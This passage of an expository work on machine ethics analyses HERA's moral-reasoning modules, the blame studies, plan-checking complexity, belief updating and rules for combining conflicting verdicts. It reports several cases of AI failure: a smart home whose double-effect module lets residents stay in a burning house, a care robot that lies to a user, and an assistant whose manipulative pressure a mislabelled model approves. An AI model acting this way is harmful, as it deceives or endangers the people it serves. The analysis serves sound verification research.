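- Mr Smith alone is responsible for his health (7).
- It is only a white lie (6).
- Lying would betray his trust (5).
- The robot should find another way to motivate him (5).

HERA's model of the lie covers the first argument fairly well, but it has no variable for trust or for Mr Smith's right to neglect his own health, and it includes no third option. An explanation extracted from this model could be logically correct and still miss what many users care about. Adding variables and options would help, but a module would also need a rule that uses them.

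### Blame as a test of the modules

Wächter and Lindner also asked the students what each robot should do, told them what it had done and asked how much blame it deserved. A higher median means more blame, on a scale up to 100.

| Dilemma | What the robot could do | Students who preferred it | Median blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | Lie to Mr Smith | 16 | 35 |
| | Not lie | 14 | 10 |
| Childcare | Let a child watch a film that the parent has forbidden | 2 | 80 |
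| | Forbid the film | 28 | 0 |
| Shopping | Donate excess change to an orphanage, at the cashier's expense | 3 | 70 |
| | Return the money | 27 | 0 |
| Coal mine | Divert a train to save four miners, killing one | 24 | 30 |
| | Let the four die | 6 | 50 |

The differences in blame were significant for the childcare and shopping dilemmas, but the difference for the lie was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

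Wächter and Lindner then added up the blame that robots following different theories would receive. A utilitarian robot would lie, allow the film, donate the money and divert the train, for a total blame of 35 + 80 + 70 + 30 = 215. A deontological robot would do the opposite each time and receive 60. A third robot, which ranks values such as conformity and benevolence, would receive 40 or 65, depending on how it broke ties. They concluded that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

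That conclusion depends heavily on what Wächter and Lindner took each theory to recommend. Their utilitarian robot allows the film because it makes the child happy, without considering the parent or any harm to the child. They also acknowledged that a utilitarian might be indifferent between the cashier and the orphanage. A utilitarian robot that forbade the film and returned the money would receive only 35 + 0 + 0 + 30 = 65. The value-ranking robot also had an unfair advantage, because they derived its ranking from the same blame ratings they used to evaluate it.

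Even a better study of this kind could not show which module is right. Slightly more students wanted the robot to lie than not, but the robot that lied received more blame, so it isn't obvious which measure a module should match. A large majority could also give the same answer on both measures and still be mistaken. A manufacturer has good reason to learn what its customers will blame a robot for, but that is a different question from what the robot should do.

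Experts can check the narrower question of what a theory implies. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked members of the public for their own judgments about a robot deceiving an older adult while sorting pills or a child while playing a game. They asked ethics experts to judge the same scenarios by applying formal frameworks, including utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. When the older adult and the child were performing badly, the public and the experts applying most of the frameworks were cautious about deception in the riskier pill-sorting task. The same method could test HERA's modules. If experts applying utilitarianism regularly rejected lies that the utilitarian module permits, the developers would have reason to look for consequences missing from the model.

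### What a hesitant robot risks

Lindner and colleagues wanted robots to signal uncertainty when their principles conflict. In a 2018 pilot study, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner found that signaling uncertainty might make people blame the robot more. They showed 80 people a video in which the robot IMMANUEL says it would push the man off the footbridge to save five people. In one version it answers directly. In the other it says "hm" and "probably", speaks more slowly and moves its head and eyes more.

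The 80 participants did not blame the hesitant robot significantly more than the confident one (p = 0.052). The 53 who had never heard of trolley problems did, giving the hesitant robot a median blame rating of 5 on a five-point scale, against 3.5 for the confident robot (p = 0.029). Stellmach and Lindner excluded the other 27 only after finding no significant difference in the full group, so this result needed confirmation. Similar proportions of people thought the push was wrong for the confident robot (73%) and the hesitant one (77%).

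Stellmach and Lindner (2019) reported two more experiments. People who did not know the dilemma again blamed the uncertain robot more, and the second experiment suggested that they did so because it seemed more human. The robot in the pilot hesitated without saying why, then recommended an action that 66 of the 80 people would not have taken. Users might respond quite differently to a robot that explained which principles conflict and then left the decision to them.

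Users might also give in to such a robot without being persuaded by its reasons. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) examined how robots' awareness of values affects people in a decision-making task. The experimenters invited the 17 participants in person, all of them Ghent University students and researchers who studied or worked in the building where the experiment took place. A group that small could reveal only large effects. To separate persuasion from pressure, an experiment could have the robots disagree with every participant but give reasons to only half of them.

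## Judging plans, uncertain values and changing contexts

The trolley, boat and lie cases each involve a single choice, values set by the modeller and unchanging circumstances. A household robot carries out long sequences of actions, may not know what its users value, and has to behave differently at night than during the day. The HERA group and its collaborators extended the modules to handle all three difficulties.

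### From single actions to plans

Judging each action separately can give the wrong verdict on the whole plan. A utilitarian module would forbid a first step that makes things slightly worse, even if a much better result depends on it. In 2019, Lindner and colleagues therefore rewrote several of the principles as tests on entire plans.

Their description of a situation uses variables with several possible values, such as a trolley that is at the start, on the left track or on the right track. Actions have preconditions and effects, and outside events happen at set times. In the trolley case, pulling the lever changes its position, and the trolley moves by itself at times 1 and 2. The modeller also states the agent's goal, which in this case is that the five people are alive. This goal replaces HERA's list of intentions.

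The value of a plan is the sum of the utilities of all the facts that are true when it ends. Harm that the agent causes and later repairs therefore doesn't count, unless the modeller adds a fact such as "someone was hurt" that stays true once it becomes true.

Two principles extend easily to plans. The duty module permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative utility. The utilitarian module permits a plan if the agent could not have reached any state with a higher total utility. This comparison is demanding because it includes states unrelated to the agent's goal. For example, the module forbids a robot's plan to make tea if the robot could have made tea and watered the plants.

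Do-no-harm needs a new definition for plans. A single action violates the principle if it leads to harm that would not have happened without it, but a plan has many actions that the agent could have left out. Suppose a room is full of smoke. A robot opens the window, which clears the smoke, and later closes it, which lets the smoke build up again. The room would also be full of smoke if the robot had done nothing, but it would be clear if the robot had left out only the second action. Lindner and colleagues count this as causing harm, so their module permits a plan only if every harm at the end would still be there whichever subset of actions the agent had left out. When the program leaves out an action, it also skips any later action that has become impossible.

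This skipping rule makes some verdicts depend on how the modeller writes the actions. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a master's project at Freiburg that built a do-no-harm planner, gives an example with a crate on a railway track. The robot walks two squares to the right, past that crate, and pushes a different crate upwards. A train then hits the crate on the track. If the robot had left out its first step, the remaining actions, "move right" and "push up", would have moved the crate off the track in time. The module therefore forbids the plan, although the train would also have crashed if the robot had never moved. But if the modeller writes the second step as "move from square B to square C", a robot that leaves out the first step is still on square A and can't carry out the second. The module skips that step too, finds no way to avoid the crash and permits the plan.

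The test for whether something is a means also has to consider subsets, this time of effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine a plan that switches on an electric light and lights a candle so that an object is visible. Deleting "the room is lit" from the effects of one action leaves the object visible, because the other action still lights the room. The program has to delete the effect from both actions to detect that the lit room is a means. Always deleting every occurrence would fail in other cases. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses doesn't change the light's final state, but deleting one does.

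In the 2017 version of double effect, the last condition adds up the values of only what the action caused, whereas the version for plans adds up the values of everything that is true at the end. Suppose ten people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, with +1 for each survival and −1 for each death. The rescue causes one survival, so the 2017 condition gives +1 and permits it. The condition for plans also counts the nine deaths, so it gives 1 − 9 = −8 and forbids the rescue. A modeller who uses the newer version to model a disaster should restore the 2017 condition.

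The 2019 paper has no plan version of the Pareto or Kantian principles, so a verdict table for plans has fewer rows.

### How much work it takes to check a plan

Lindner and colleagues also worked out how hard it is to check a given plan under each principle.

| Principle | Complexity | What the program may have to examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | polynomial time | each action once |
| Do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm, double effect | co-NP-complete | every subset of the plan's actions or effects |
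| Utilitarian, Asimov's first law | PSPACE-complete | every state that the agent could have reached |

These terms describe how the work grows with the size of the problem in the worst case. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, which computer scientists treat as manageable. For a problem in co-NP, a "no" answer has a short proof. To show that a plan violates do-no-harm, it is enough to name the actions that the agent should have left out, and a program can check this quickly. A "yes" answer may require going through all the subsets of actions, whose number doubles with each extra action. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class.

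The utilitarian check is probably harder because it has to consider plans that the agent never proposed. A plan with ten actions has 1,024 subsets. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) counts 64 possible plans for an agent with four available actions, if order matters and no action is used twice. The same formula gives 9,864,100 plans for ten available actions. If the agent may repeat actions, the better plan can be too long to write down in practice.

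The proof for utilitarianism shows how a simple plan can be hard to judge. It takes any planning puzzle and gives the agent one point for pressing a button that is always available, and one more for a prize it can collect only after solving the puzzle. The plan "press the button" is then permissible under utilitarianism exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A program that could quickly judge such one-step plans could therefore quickly tell whether any planning puzzle is solvable.

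Benninger tested how do-no-harm affects plan length and planning time on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes crates around a grid. In this version, the player can also run over a cat or leave a crate in front of a train. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner found a five-step solution that kills the cat. The shortest harmless solution that the new planner found took 22 steps, and two versions of the planner found it in under 0.7 seconds. Benninger then added a train crash that the player could not prevent. The same two versions then took 12 to 15 minutes, and three other versions had not finished after an hour.

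The difference comes from harm that isn't the robot's fault, which a rescue robot would often encounter. The program has nothing to check if the final state contains no harm, but if there is an unavoidable crash, it has to go through 2^22 = 4,194,304 subsets of the plan to establish that the robot did not cause it.

Stenseke concludes from a wider set of complexity results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That follows only if a perfect machine must solve every problem exactly, however large. A robot that compares three short plans can get exact verdicts from all its modules, and Stenseke accepts that small problems may cause no trouble in practice. The more immediate problem for a multi-theory reasoner is that its modules finish at different times. A robot with one second to decide might have a verdict from its duty module but not from its utilitarian one, so the time limit would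 determine which theories it could use.

Later planning systems have the same difficulty. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that deciding whether a plan exists that satisfies all of an agent's moral requirements is PSPACE-complete. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) uses several theories to judge plans whose actions have probabilistic outcomes.

### Cake or Death

A robot may also be unsure which outcomes are good. In 2017, Lindner and colleagues handled this by giving HERA several causal agency models of the same situation, each with its own utilities and probability. They called the result a doxastic causal agency model, from the Greek word for belief.

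Their example is Cake or Death, a puzzle by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A robot can bake three people a cake or kill them, and it doesn't know which is right. The cake is worth +1 or −1 and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3, which makes four models. The robot first gives each model a probability of 0.25. It then sees someone praise a cake and later sees someone sanction a killing.

Lindner and colleagues assume that people praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it isn't. Sanctions work the same way for bad things. After each observation, the robot multiplies the probability of each model by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the model in which only cake is good, praise for a cake gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The four products add up to 0.50, so the model's new probability is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

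| | Both bad | Only cake good | Only deaths good | Both good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability at the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After praise for a cake | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| After a sanction for a death | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Utilitarian module permits | baking | baking | killing | killing |
| Double effect permits | neither | baking | killing | both |
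| Pareto module permits | both | baking | killing | both |

The "belief in permissibility" of an option under a theory is the total probability of the models in which that theory permits it. For baking under double effect, the total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

| Module | Baking: start, after praise, after sanction | Killing: start, after praise, after sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
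| Double effect | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.36 |

All three theories end up favouring the cake. The Pareto figures are higher because the Pareto module permits more. If cake and deaths are both bad, each option avoids a harm that the other causes, so the module permits both, including the killing.

The praise for cake doesn't change the utilitarian figures. The utility of killing is larger in magnitude, whether positive or negative, so the utilitarian verdict depends only on whether deaths are good. Lindner and colleagues suggested testing this prediction on people, but the prediction depends on the robot having only two options. If the robot can also do nothing, with a utility of 0, the praise does matter. Utilitarianism then permits baking only if cake is good and deaths are bad, and the belief that baking is permissible goes from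 0.25 to 0.40 to 0.64.

The robot is also easy to mislead, because the update treats praise from anyone as equally good evidence. If the robot later saw two people praise a killing, its utilitarian belief that killing is permissible would rise from 0.20 to 0.80.

These probabilities express uncertainty within each theory. The utilitarian 0.80 is the probability that baking is permissible if utilitarianism is correct, and the robot is unsure only about which outcomes are good. HERA cannot combine the three rows into one number because the model does not include a credence in each theory, meaning a probability that the theory is correct.

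### Guards for changing circumstances

Sometimes the values are known but depend on the situation. For example, people need light in the evening but not while they sleep. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) handle this by attaching a guard, which is a logical formula such as "night" or "fire", to each change in the model. If the guard is true according to the robot's current beliefs, an update function changes the relevant parts of the model, such as utilities, goals or background facts.

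For example, a smart home might turn off unneeded lights. Having the lights off is always worth +1, because it saves electricity. Poor visibility is worth −10 in the evening and 0 at night. Turning off the lights in the evening therefore gives 1 − 10 = −9, so the home leaves them on. At night it gives 1 + 0 = 1, so the home turns them off.

Dennis and colleagues built this into the HERA-based system Juno, which repeats the following cycle:

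1. Juno receives information from its sensors and draws further conclusions from it.
2. It returns to a default model and applies the update for every guard that is true. Starting from the default each time prevents old changes from piling up.
3. It builds a HERA model and asks an ethical module which actions are permissible.
4. It chooses one of them and carries it out. If no action is permissible, it does nothing.

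Several guards can be true at once, for instance "night" and "fire". Dennis and colleagues require that such guards never give the same item different values, so the order of the updates doesn't matter. This requirement rules out conflicts between contexts, and they left how to resolve them for later work.

The same change of context can affect two theories differently. In one example, noisy children are disturbing a parent, and a smart home can quieten them by turning on a games console. The utilitarian module turns it on whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap presents, but the Kantian module allows this only when the parent wants to wrap presents. In both cases the children's quiet is a means to the parent's goal, but the children benefit only from the wrapped presents.

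### The smart home that would not evacuate

The guards did not prevent the failure that Dennis and Fisher reported in 2024, in which the double-effect module forbade the home from evacuating people during a fire at night. The home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or neither. People leave only if the home attempts an evacuation and they can see, and they are safe only if they leave. The table applies the five conditions of double effect to each option, with the lights valued at −1 and safety at +10. It assumes that a fire makes the house dangerous, a rule that *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) includes but the model printed in 2024 omits.

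| Option | Result | Total | Conditions that fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | people stay in the dark | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Lights only | people can see but stay | −1 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Evacuation only | people can't find their way out | 0 | 3, 5 |
| Both | people leave and are safe | 9 | 2, 3, 4 |

Doing both has by far the best result, but it uses a bad means and lacks a good aim. It also fails the second condition, because the home intends the lights to be on. No option passes, so Juno's cycle would do nothing about the house fire.

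The 2021 home already had a "fire" guard that reduced the penalty for leaving the house to zero, and a modeller could add a similar guard for the lights. If safety were also listed as an aim, the evacuation would then be permissible. But the same fault would recur if someone fell down the stairs at night and the home needed light to help them. Dennis and Fisher's preferred repair, attaching the −1 to the electricity used, covers that case as well.

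The 2021 paper did include a successful proof about fires. Dennis and colleagues used a model checker to examine every possible combination and sequence of contexts, and proved this property for the utilitarian and Kantian agents:

□(B(fire) ⇒ ◇D(evacuate))

The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. The proof does not cover smoke detectors that fail, because it starts from the agent's belief. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so an agent that waited an hour would still satisfy the formula.

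The Kantian result also depends heavily on utilitarianism. The Kantian module only rules options out, and on a quiet evening it would permit evacuating the house just as it would permit turning on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore had the utilitarian module choose among the actions that the Kantian one permitted. The proof covers this combination, and the Kantian module alone would not guarantee an evacuation.

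### Why approval from stakeholders is not enough

People disagree about many moral dilemmas, so developers often have no agreed answer to test a system against. They commonly ask the people the system affects what they value, write these values into the model, and have those people approve it. The system is then supposed to be correct by construction.

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home as a counterexample. Every entry in the model looks reasonable, such as that lights use electricity and that safety is worth far more. A resident could approve the whole list without noticing that, under double effect, people would be trapped in a burning house. The developers had also missed this. The case went unpublished until 2024, partly because those who worked on the 2021 paper could not agree on how to fix the problem.

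Careful interviews might not have caught the problem, because it arises from combining the values with the fourth condition of double effect. Residents would need to see what the system does with their values. Dennis and colleagues also asked who gets consulted, who is left out, and when society's values should override a user's. Seeking approval can't settle these questions, because someone has to decide whose approval counts.

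Dennis and Fisher propose verifying two kinds of property:

- **The program follows its theory.** One of their robots protects a person from hazards by ranking possible tasks under Asimov's laws. The model checker tried every possible ranking of two or three tasks. It confirmed that the robot broke the third law, which requires it to protect itself, only if every other task broke the first or second.
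- **The rules give the right answer in specific scenarios.** An uncrewed aircraft has to make an emergency landing, and its rules put people first, then animals, the aircraft and property. The model checker varied which landing sites were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a public road only if there was no empty field.

The smart home shows why developers need the second kind of check. Its double-effect module was working as designed, so the program would have passed a check that it follows its theory. The fault appears only in a scenario with a fire at night. Dennis's slides also list basic safety and legal requirements as properties to check, whichever theory the system uses.

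Scenario checks are also useful for a system that learns its values. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could rerun a standard set of scenarios after each change and flag preferences that lead to bad results. The Cake or Death robot could do this after each observation. A scenario in which nobody should be killed would catch the effect of the two people who praised a killing.

Other researchers start from practical rules instead of ethical theories. Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that first checks a set of social, legal and ethical rules for conflicts and redundancy, then verifies a model of the robot against them. They tried it on a firefighting drone and an assistive robot. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that designers can't foresee all the relevant preferences and contexts. They want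 systems to learn people's preferences during use and negotiate between them, within fixed legal and safety limits. For example, a drone that monitors wildlife would always obey aviation rules, but could adjust how closely it approaches animals according to the season and local opinion. Their proposal is a research agenda, and it would make verification harder because developers can't check in advance the values a system will learn during use.

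Any proof that a program obeys its rules also depends on how the situation is described. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to influence a user. If the description labels this pressure as non-manipulative, a program with a rule against manipulation can approve it, and the proof remains valid.

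## Resolving disagreement by vetoes, rankings, votes and credences

Rules for turning conflicting verdicts into one decision need different amounts of information. A veto needs only the verdict table. A ranking also needs an order of importance for the modules, and a weighted vote needs a credence in each theory and often a number for how good or bad each option is. None of the theories supplies this extra information, so somebody has to add it.

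### Vetoes

Under a veto, an option is permissible only if every module permits it. HERA's three original modules all permit throwing the switch in the trolley case and throwing the biggest person overboard in the boat case, so a veto permits both. The care robot has no permissible option, because double effect forbids the lie and the utilitarian module forbids refraining. A veto also rules out all three experimental treatments, since the ban on killing and the Kantian rule each forbid all three. Adding a module can remove permitted options but never add any, so a reasoner that includes more theories is more likely to have no permissible option.

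Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, partly avoid this by applying their tests in a particular order. A plan must pass all three:

- **Generalisation.** The agent can rationally believe that its reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. An ambulance that uses its siren on every trip to arrive sooner fails, because other drivers would learn to ignore sirens.
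- **Autonomy.** The plan is compatible with other people's ethical plans, unless those people have given informed consent.
- **Utility.** The plan creates at least as much total utility as any available alternative that passes the other two tests.

Because of the last condition, an acceptable plan can't be ranked below an alternative that fails generalisation or autonomy. The same order would help the care robot. If double effect came first, it would rule out the lie, and refraining would be permissible because the utilitarian module would have no other option to compare it with. The original proposal doesn't fully separate the steps, because the autonomy test protects only ethical plans, and whether a plan is ethical depends partly on its utility.

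In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Failing to brake fails the autonomy test because it is incompatible with any plan of the pedestrian's that requires staying alive and unhurt. Braking passes because the driver can rationally believe that the car behind might avoid a crash, even if this is improbable. Braking is the only plan left, so the driver must brake and there are no utilities to compare. The same reasoning would require braking in front of a full coach that was almost certain to crash, because the autonomy test ignores probabilities and rules out the alternative before the utility test is applied.

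Kim and colleagues give no rule for cases in which every plan fails. For example, a driver who is certain to hit one of two pedestrians would apparently violate autonomy either way.

### An ethical constraint on an ordinary task

A veto is easier to use when the machine already has a job and ethics only limits how it does the job. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, express this as an optimisation problem:

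maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π)

Here π is a policy, which specifies an action for every state the machine might be in. V(π) is the policy's value for the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the chosen ethical framework. The task and the ethics stay separate, so nobody has to decide how many saved minutes are worth one dangerous manoeuvre. The *Morality.js* library uses this design.

The framework was tested on a simulated self-driving car that had to cross a city. The "price of morality" is the value the car loses by following the framework, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy. Value here depends on travel time.

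| Framework | Requirement | Price on three trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Divine command theory | Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55%, 15.33%, 20.12% |
| Divine command theory, stricter | Also drive below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13%, 22.35%, 27.92% |
| Duties, low tolerance | Keep the expected penalty for careless or needlessly slow driving to 3 | 16.07%, 16.52%, 24.30% |
| Duties, high tolerance | Keep the same penalty to 9 | 7.91%, 7.15%, 18.87% |
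| Virtue ethics | Drive as a cautious exemplary driver would | 21.13%, 22.35%, 27.92% |
| Virtue ethics, stricter | Also avoid highways, the school and the college | 40.89%, 94.43%, 30.28% |

The stricter divine command framework and the simpler virtue framework have identical prices. Both make the car drive at the speed limit in light pedestrian traffic and below it in heavy traffic.

The virtue ethics results also don't match the published definition. The definition permits any action that appears in at least one exemplary trip, so adding exemplary trips should loosen the constraint and lower the price. The price rises instead, which suggests that the experiment treated the second set of trips as a further restriction.

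Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to enforce a set of driving rules, once with the duties framework and once by changing the car's rewards directly. The car could break the milder speed rules at most once on average, and it could never drive at high speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. Every policy made with the framework met the requirements and was optimal for the task, while most policies made by changing the rewards were too aggressive or too slow. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the framework and 45 without it. However, the requirements limited the expected number of violations, which is just what the duties framework does. A study of seven people working on one well-matched problem can't show that the method would help with a requirement that is harder to express.

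Each of these cars follows one framework. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that developers could handle conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several frameworks, which again gives each framework a veto. If no policy satisfies them all, the developer has to reconsider the design. The frameworks in the table would not conflict, because a car that follows the strictest one also satisfies the others.

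### Rankings and tie-breaks

Cointe and colleagues rank the principles instead. Their first example is a version of the case of the murderer at the door. An agent can tell a killer where the intended victim is hiding, lie, or refuse to answer. The table lists the agent's principles from most to least important.

| Principle | Tell | Lie | Refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double effect | passes | fails | passes |
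| Avoid whatever a moral rule forbids | fails | fails | passes |
| Do what a moral rule or a desire supports | passes | passes | passes |

The program uses a lexicographic order, comparing actions on the most important principle and moving to the next one only if they tie. Telling and refusing tie on double effect, and refusing wins on the second principle. Without the tie-break, the program would accept both.

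Refusing passes every principle and would win under any order, so the example does not test the ranking. If the agent could not refuse, telling the killer would win under every order, because it passes every principle that lying passes and also passes double effect. No resolution rule can correct that result, so someone would have to change the principles or the description of the case.

A ranking can also leave a tie unbroken. In the Robin Hood program, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian pass and fail the same six principles. All three lose to the gift to Paul, but if that gift were impossible and Robin Hood cared most about satisfying his desires, the program could not choose among them.

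A ranking can still produce a choice when the top module forbids every option, unlike a veto. If the Kantian rule came first in the three-treatment case, all the treatments would fail it equally and the next module would determine the choice. With helpfulness as the value, putting double effect first selects Beta, putting act utilitarianism first selects Gamma, and putting the least bad consequence first selects Alpha. Whoever orders the modules can therefore select any of the three treatments.

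A utilitarian tie-break, like the one in Dennis and colleagues' smart home, is a ranking with utilitarianism last. In the medical case under a right to life, double effect permits Alpha and Beta, and the tie-break selects Alpha by 60 to 50. The tie-break is a sensible way to get a decision from modules that only rule options out, but utility can never override a higher module. If double effect comes first, the care robot may not tell its lie even if the lie would save a thousand lives.

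Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object to a fixed order of values for a related reason. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but it doesn't follow that a child's welfare always matters more than a promise. If the child only wanted company and the friend was waiting for a promised lift to hospital, the promise would come first. A fixed ranking of the two values would get one of these cases wrong.

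### Counting verdicts

Counting avoids the need for a ranking by giving every module one vote. These are the numbers of modules, out of eight, that permit each treatment:

| Model of the Good | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Right to life | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Under helpfulness, no treatment has a majority, and Beta and Gamma tie for first place. Under the right to life, Alpha wins clearly. Switching the theory of the Good changes several votes at once, because many modules use the same weights.

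The count also depends on how finely the developer divides the theories. Suppose the developer adds a version of act utilitarianism that compares average instead of total utility. All the treatments involve 100 patients, so the new module returns the same verdicts as the old one, and Gamma wins by 5 to 4. If the developer adds HERA's version of double effect instead, Beta wins by 5 to 4. Neither module adds a new moral consideration relevant to the case.

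Grouping similar modules doesn't remove the problem. Five of the eight modules are consequentialist and three are duty-based. If each group has one vote and divides it equally among its members, Beta gets 3/5 + 1/3 = 0.93, Gamma gets 4/5 = 0.80 and Alpha gets 3/5 = 0.60. This breaks the tie in favour of Beta, but only because someone chose to use two groups and to put double effect with the duty-based modules.

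### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

A designer who finds some theories more plausible than others can give each one a credence. The standard proposal is then to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Each theory assigns every option a choiceworthiness, a number for how strongly the theory favours it. The expected choiceworthiness of option a is

EC(a) = C₁W₁(a) + C₂W₂(a) + ...

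where Cᵢ is the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a under that theory. The agent chooses the option with the highest result.

This example uses the numbers from *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) for the case with five people on the main track. The paper's utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, and its deontological theory counts only harm the agent causes.

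| | Credence | Throw the switch | Refrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | 0.5 | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −1 | −2.5 |

The agent throws the switch. With these numbers, it would do so at any credence in utilitarianism above 0.2.

If the modeller writes −10 instead of −1 for throwing the switch under deontology, refraining still ranks higher under that theory, which provides no basis for choosing between the two numbers. But the expected choiceworthiness of throwing the switch falls to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−10) = −5.5, so the agent refrains. It would now throw the switch only if its credence in utilitarianism were above 0.71. Ecoffet and Lehman compare this to adding "utils" to "micro-utils". Utilitarianism measures harm to people and deontology measures something like responsibility for harm, and there is no agreed way to convert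 one into the other.

A theory that uses very large numbers can dominate the decision even if its credence is very low. Suppose the credences are 0.60 in utilitarianism, 0.39 in the original deontology and 0.01 in a theory that gives throwing the switch −1,000 and refraining 0. The last theory contributes −10 to throwing the switch. The totals are −10.99 for throwing it and −3 for refraining, so a theory with a credence of 1% decides the case. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) calls this problem fanaticism. Absolute prohibitions are especially hard to handle, because if violating one counts as infinitely bad, any credence above zero decides the matter, and any finite number makes the prohibition less than absolute.

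### Why verdicts do not add up

HERA's utilitarian module calculates totals that could serve as choiceworthiness numbers, but modules such as double effect return only a verdict.

Knoks and Slavkovik explain why converting one kind of answer into the other changes more than its format. Good and bad come in degrees, allow a neutral point and depend on the alternatives, but on their account right and wrong have none of these features. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. They argue that a reward can represent how good something is but not that it is right. They also expect moral reasons to differ in kind, so that they can't always be added together like numbers.

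The same difficulty arises if a programmer adds up the verdicts on the care robot's lie. The utilitarian totals are 4 for lying and −5 for refraining. If utilitarianism and double effect each get a credence of 0.5, and "forbidden" counts as −k and "permissible" as 0, then lying scores 2 − k/2 and refraining scores −2.5. The robot lies if k is less than 9 and refrains if k is more than 9. Double effect forbids the lie but gives the programmer no way to work out k.

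Adding up credences makes more sense than adding up scores, because the total credence of the theories that permit an option is the probability that the option is permissible. HERA's Cake or Death robot could combine its three rows this way. With credences of 0.5 in utilitarianism, 0.3 in double effect and 0.2 in the Pareto principle, the probability that baking is permissible would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.83, and the probability for killing would be 0.23. This method needs no exchange rate between theories, but it treats a trivial wrong and a massacre alike, so a robot using it would take a 10% risk of committing murder to avoid an 11% risk of telling a wrongful lie.

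### Equal influence through normalisation

Another approach is to rescale each theory's scores so that no theory has more influence merely because its numbers are larger. Variance normalisation subtracts a theory's average score from each of its scores and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Multiplying all the deontological scores by ten then has no effect, because the standard deviation also becomes ten times larger.

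When there are only two options, normalising each theory's scores by their variance removes any information about how much is at stake. The option a theory ranks higher gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether five lives are at stake or five million. The option favoured by theories with more than half of the total credence therefore always wins. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging the variance over all the situations the agent encounters, so a theory's vote is stronger when more is at stake than usual by that theory's standards.

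In training, the number of people on the main track varied evenly from 1 to 10. If every episode were a single choice between throwing the switch and refraining, utilitarianism would need a credence of about 0.84 to win with two people on the track, 0.57 with five and 0.37 with ten. This pattern is reasonable but depends on the other cases in the training set. A program like HERA, which receives one handwritten model at a time, has no such set, so its developers would have to invent one.

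### Borda voting

Some theories may only rank the options, without specifying how much better one is than another. The philosopher William MacAskill recommends the Borda rule for these theories and explains it in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*. Under each theory, an option scores one point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results for each option.

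In the medical case with helpfulness as the value, act utilitarianism ranks Gamma first, Beta second and Alpha third. Double effect permits only Beta, so it can rank Beta first and the other two tied for second.

| | Credence | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarianism | 0.64 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Double effect | 0.36 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Weighted total | | −1.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

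Gamma wins. Now suppose the modeller lists Alpha, which neither theory prefers, as two options, a morning dose and an evening dose with identical results. Beta now ranks above one more option under both theories, while Gamma does so only under utilitarianism. The totals become 1.72 for Beta and 1.56 for Gamma, so the doctor should now prescribe Beta instead of Gamma.

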